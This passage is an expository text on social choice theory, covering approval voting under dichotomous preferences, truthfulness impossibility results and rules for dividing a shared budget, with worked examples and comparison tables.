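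On the scale from 0 to 1, a voter who divides the candidates into approved and disapproved values the approved ones at 1 and the others at 0. A candidate's total value is then its number of approvals, so approval voting always elects a candidate with the highest total. It gives the same result as range voting with honest scores, which is the benchmark for the welfare ratio. The winner is never Pareto-dominated, because a dominating candidate would have all the winner's approvals and at least one more.

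Breaking ballot ties by name and then applying a truthful rule for strict rankings would also be truthful, but the completed ballots do not show which candidates each voter approved. For example, with candidates *a*, *b* and *c*, a voter who approves only *a* and a voter who approves *a* and *b* both end up with the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*.

The loss can be large. Suppose every value in the earlier election with 30 candidates and 38 voters is rounded to 0 or 1, so that 29 voters each approve one candidate and the other nine each approve four, including *x*. If *x* comes last in the name order, breaking ties by name produces the same strict ballots as before. A truthful ordinal rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike on strict rankings therefore achieves at most about 27% of the best total. Approval voting elects *x*, who has nine approvals, while no other candidate has more than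 two.

### What goes wrong with three levels

Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, and five other voters each approve one candidate. Voter 1 will approve *a* but has to decide whether to approve *b* as well.

| Other voters | Winner if voter 1 approves only *a* | Winner if voter 1 approves *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Two approve *b*, three approve *c* | *c*, by 3 votes to 2 | *b*, after a 3–3 tie |
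| Two approve *a*, three approve *b* | *a*, after a 3–3 tie | *b*, by 4 votes to 3 |

Voting for *b* helps voter 1 in the first election but hurts in the second. If a rule treated the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* as approval of *a* alone, voter 1 would gain in the first election by claiming to like *b* as much as *a*. If it treated the ranking as approval of both *a* and *b*, voter 1 would gain in the second by claiming to dislike *b* as much as *c*.

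With three levels of preference, a sensible approval ballot never includes a candidate while leaving out one the voter prefers. Brams and Fishburn show that this fails with four levels. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, while everyone else approves either *a* and *b* or *c* and *d*. If one camp is likely to win by at least two votes but the voter can't tell which, voting for *a* and *c* but not *b* may be best. Whichever camp is larger, this ballot elects the one of its two candidates that the voter prefers.

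With at least three voters and three candidates, no truthful rule for all weak rankings agrees with approval voting whenever every voter sorts the candidates into just two classes, however the rule treats rankings with more than two.

1. If all voters had the same single favourite, that candidate would have to win for certain. Otherwise, as the voters switched one at a time to approving only that candidate, one of them would gain.
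2. By Hylland's theorem, whenever every voter has a single favourite, the rule must draw a voter with fixed probabilities and elect that voter's favourite.
3. If one voter approves only *b* and all the others approve only *a*, approval voting elects *a* for certain. The rule must therefore never draw the lone voter. Since any voter could be the lone one, the rule could never draw anybody.

The welfare ratio of 1 therefore does not raise the guarantee for weak rankings in general, which covers voters with any number of preference levels and requires truthfulness from all of them.

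Approval voting is not truthful when preferences are only very close to two classes, because truthfulness rules out gains of any size from lying and a voter may still gain a little. Suppose every value is within ε of 0 or 1, as in the worst cases for ordinal rules, and voters approve the candidates they value near 1. Approval voting then achieves almost the best total value, and no voter can gain more than ε by lying. If the voter approves the winner under honest voting, at most ε is left to gain. If not, a lie can only elect another candidate worth at most ε to that voter.

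### Lotteries and shared budgets

In *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) found that approval voting with a fair draw among the leading candidates is anonymous, neutral, truthful and efficient. No rule has all four properties for weak rankings in general when there are at least four voters and four candidates. Voters who only approve or disapprove can compare any two lotteries, because only the chance of getting an approved candidate matters to them.

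The probabilities can also stand for shares of time or money. A club might divide its meetings among several days, or a city might divide its budget among projects. Each voter then wants as much as possible to go to the options they approve. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* (Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, 2020) gives an example in which six voters approve only *a* and four approve only *b*. Approval voting gives everything to *a*, although a split of 60% to 40% may seem fairer.

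The conditional utilitarian rule produces that split. It gives each of the *n* voters control of 1/*n* of the budget and spends that share on whichever of the voter's approved options have the most approvals overall. As a lottery, this is random dictatorship with approval voting among the drawn voter's favourites. The rule is truthful because an honest voter's own share goes entirely to options they approve, and they take part in an approval vote over how each other share is spent. When every voter only approves or disapproves, approval voting can settle the drawn voter's tie among any number of favourites, whereas majority vote could settle it only between two.

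A third approach, the Nash product rule, maximises the product of the voters' utilities, where a voter's utility is the part of the budget that goes to options they approve. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) compares the three rules when five voters approve {*a*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} respectively.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Efficient | Truthful | Something for every voter |
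|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditional utilitarian | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

The conditional utilitarian result is wasteful, because moving the 10% from *c* to *a* and the 10% from *d* to *b* would help the first voter and leave the others as well off as before.

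### Why no rule has all three properties

Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that no anonymous, neutral, efficient and truthful rule can guarantee every voter a utility of at least 1/*n* when there are at least five voters and 17 candidates. They conjectured that no such rule can guarantee every voter any positive amount of utility. Brandt and colleagues proved this for at least six voters and four candidates, without assuming anonymity or neutrality.

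If the rule must also be anonymous and neutral, five voters are enough, and the proof is short. In a later talk, also called *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) presented it as follows.

1. Let the voters approve {*a*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*}. Exchanging *b* and *c* gives the same ballots in different hands, so *b* and *c* receive equal amounts. Voter 4 must get something, so both amounts are positive. Voter 5 does not approve *c* and therefore has a utility below 1.
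2. Let voter 5 report {*b*, *d*} instead. Exchanging *c* and *d* now gives the same ballots, so these two receive equal amounts. If the amounts were positive, moving *c*'s to *a* and *d*'s to *b* would help voter 1 and hurt nobody. An efficient rule must therefore give *c* and *d* nothing.
3. The whole budget now goes to *a* and *b*, both of which voter 5 truly approves. The lie has raised voter 5's utility to 1.

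Under the Nash product rule, this lie raises voter 5's utility from about 0.87 to 1.

The researchers used a SAT solver to prove the theorem that does not assume anonymity or neutrality, and the proof goes through 386 elections. The theorem excludes even rules that are safe only against extreme lies, such as a lie that directs the entire budget to options the liar approves.

### What a fair share costs

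Giving every voter a fair share lowers total welfare, whether or not the rule is truthful. In an election of the kind Michorzewski and colleagues use, ten voters approve only *x*, and each of 100 others approves only a candidate of their own. If every voter must have a utility of at least 1/110, at least 100/110 of the budget must go to the 100 other candidates. The total utility is then at most about 1.8, compared with 10 if the whole budget goes to *x*. With *n* voters and *m* candidates, no rule that gives each voter a utility of at least 1/*n* can guarantee more than 2/√*m* of the best total.

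The conditional utilitarian rule comes close to that limit. All truthful extensions of random dictatorship have the same welfare ratio when voters can submit any ranking with ties, but their guarantees differ when every voter only approves or disapproves of each candidate.

| How the rule chooses among the drawn voter's approved candidates | Guaranteed part of the best total | With 1,001 candidates |
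|---|---|---|
| Most approvals overall (conditional utilitarian) | Between 2/√*m* − 2/*m* and 2/√*m* | About 6% |
| Fair draw | At most of order *m*^(−2/3) | At most 2.8% |
| Name order | Order 1/*m* | At most 0.1% |

The last row follows from larger versions of the earlier eleven-candidate election with *x* last in the name order. Typical results are much better than the worst case. In simulated elections with 1,000 voters, Michorzewski and colleagues found that the conditional utilitarian rule averaged 92% to 99% of the best total, depending on how they generated the preferences.

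Sometimes the organisers can stop people from using options they claim to dislike, for example by barring members from club meetings they said they could not attend. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) shows that honesty is then always best under the egalitarian rule, which first makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Suppose three voters approve the meeting times {*a*, *b*}, {*b*} and {*c*}. The rule holds half the meetings at *b* and half at *c*. If voter 1 claims to like only *a*, each time gets a third of the meetings, and without exclusion voter 1 can attend two thirds of them instead of half. With exclusion, voter 1 can attend only the third held at *a*. The egalitarian rule is also efficient and gives each of the *n* voters a time they approve for at least 1/*n* of the meetings.

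Without exclusion, some rules still limit how much a voter can gain by lying. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, prove that a lie can at most double a voter's utility under the Nash product rule. Under the egalitarian rule, the maximum factor grows in proportion to the number of candidates. A factor of two is the best possible for any rule that satisfies average fair share, which requires that whenever all members of a group approve a common candidate, their average utility is at least the group's fraction of the electorate. In their simulations, some voter could gain by lying under the Nash product rule in almost every election, but the gains were never substantial.
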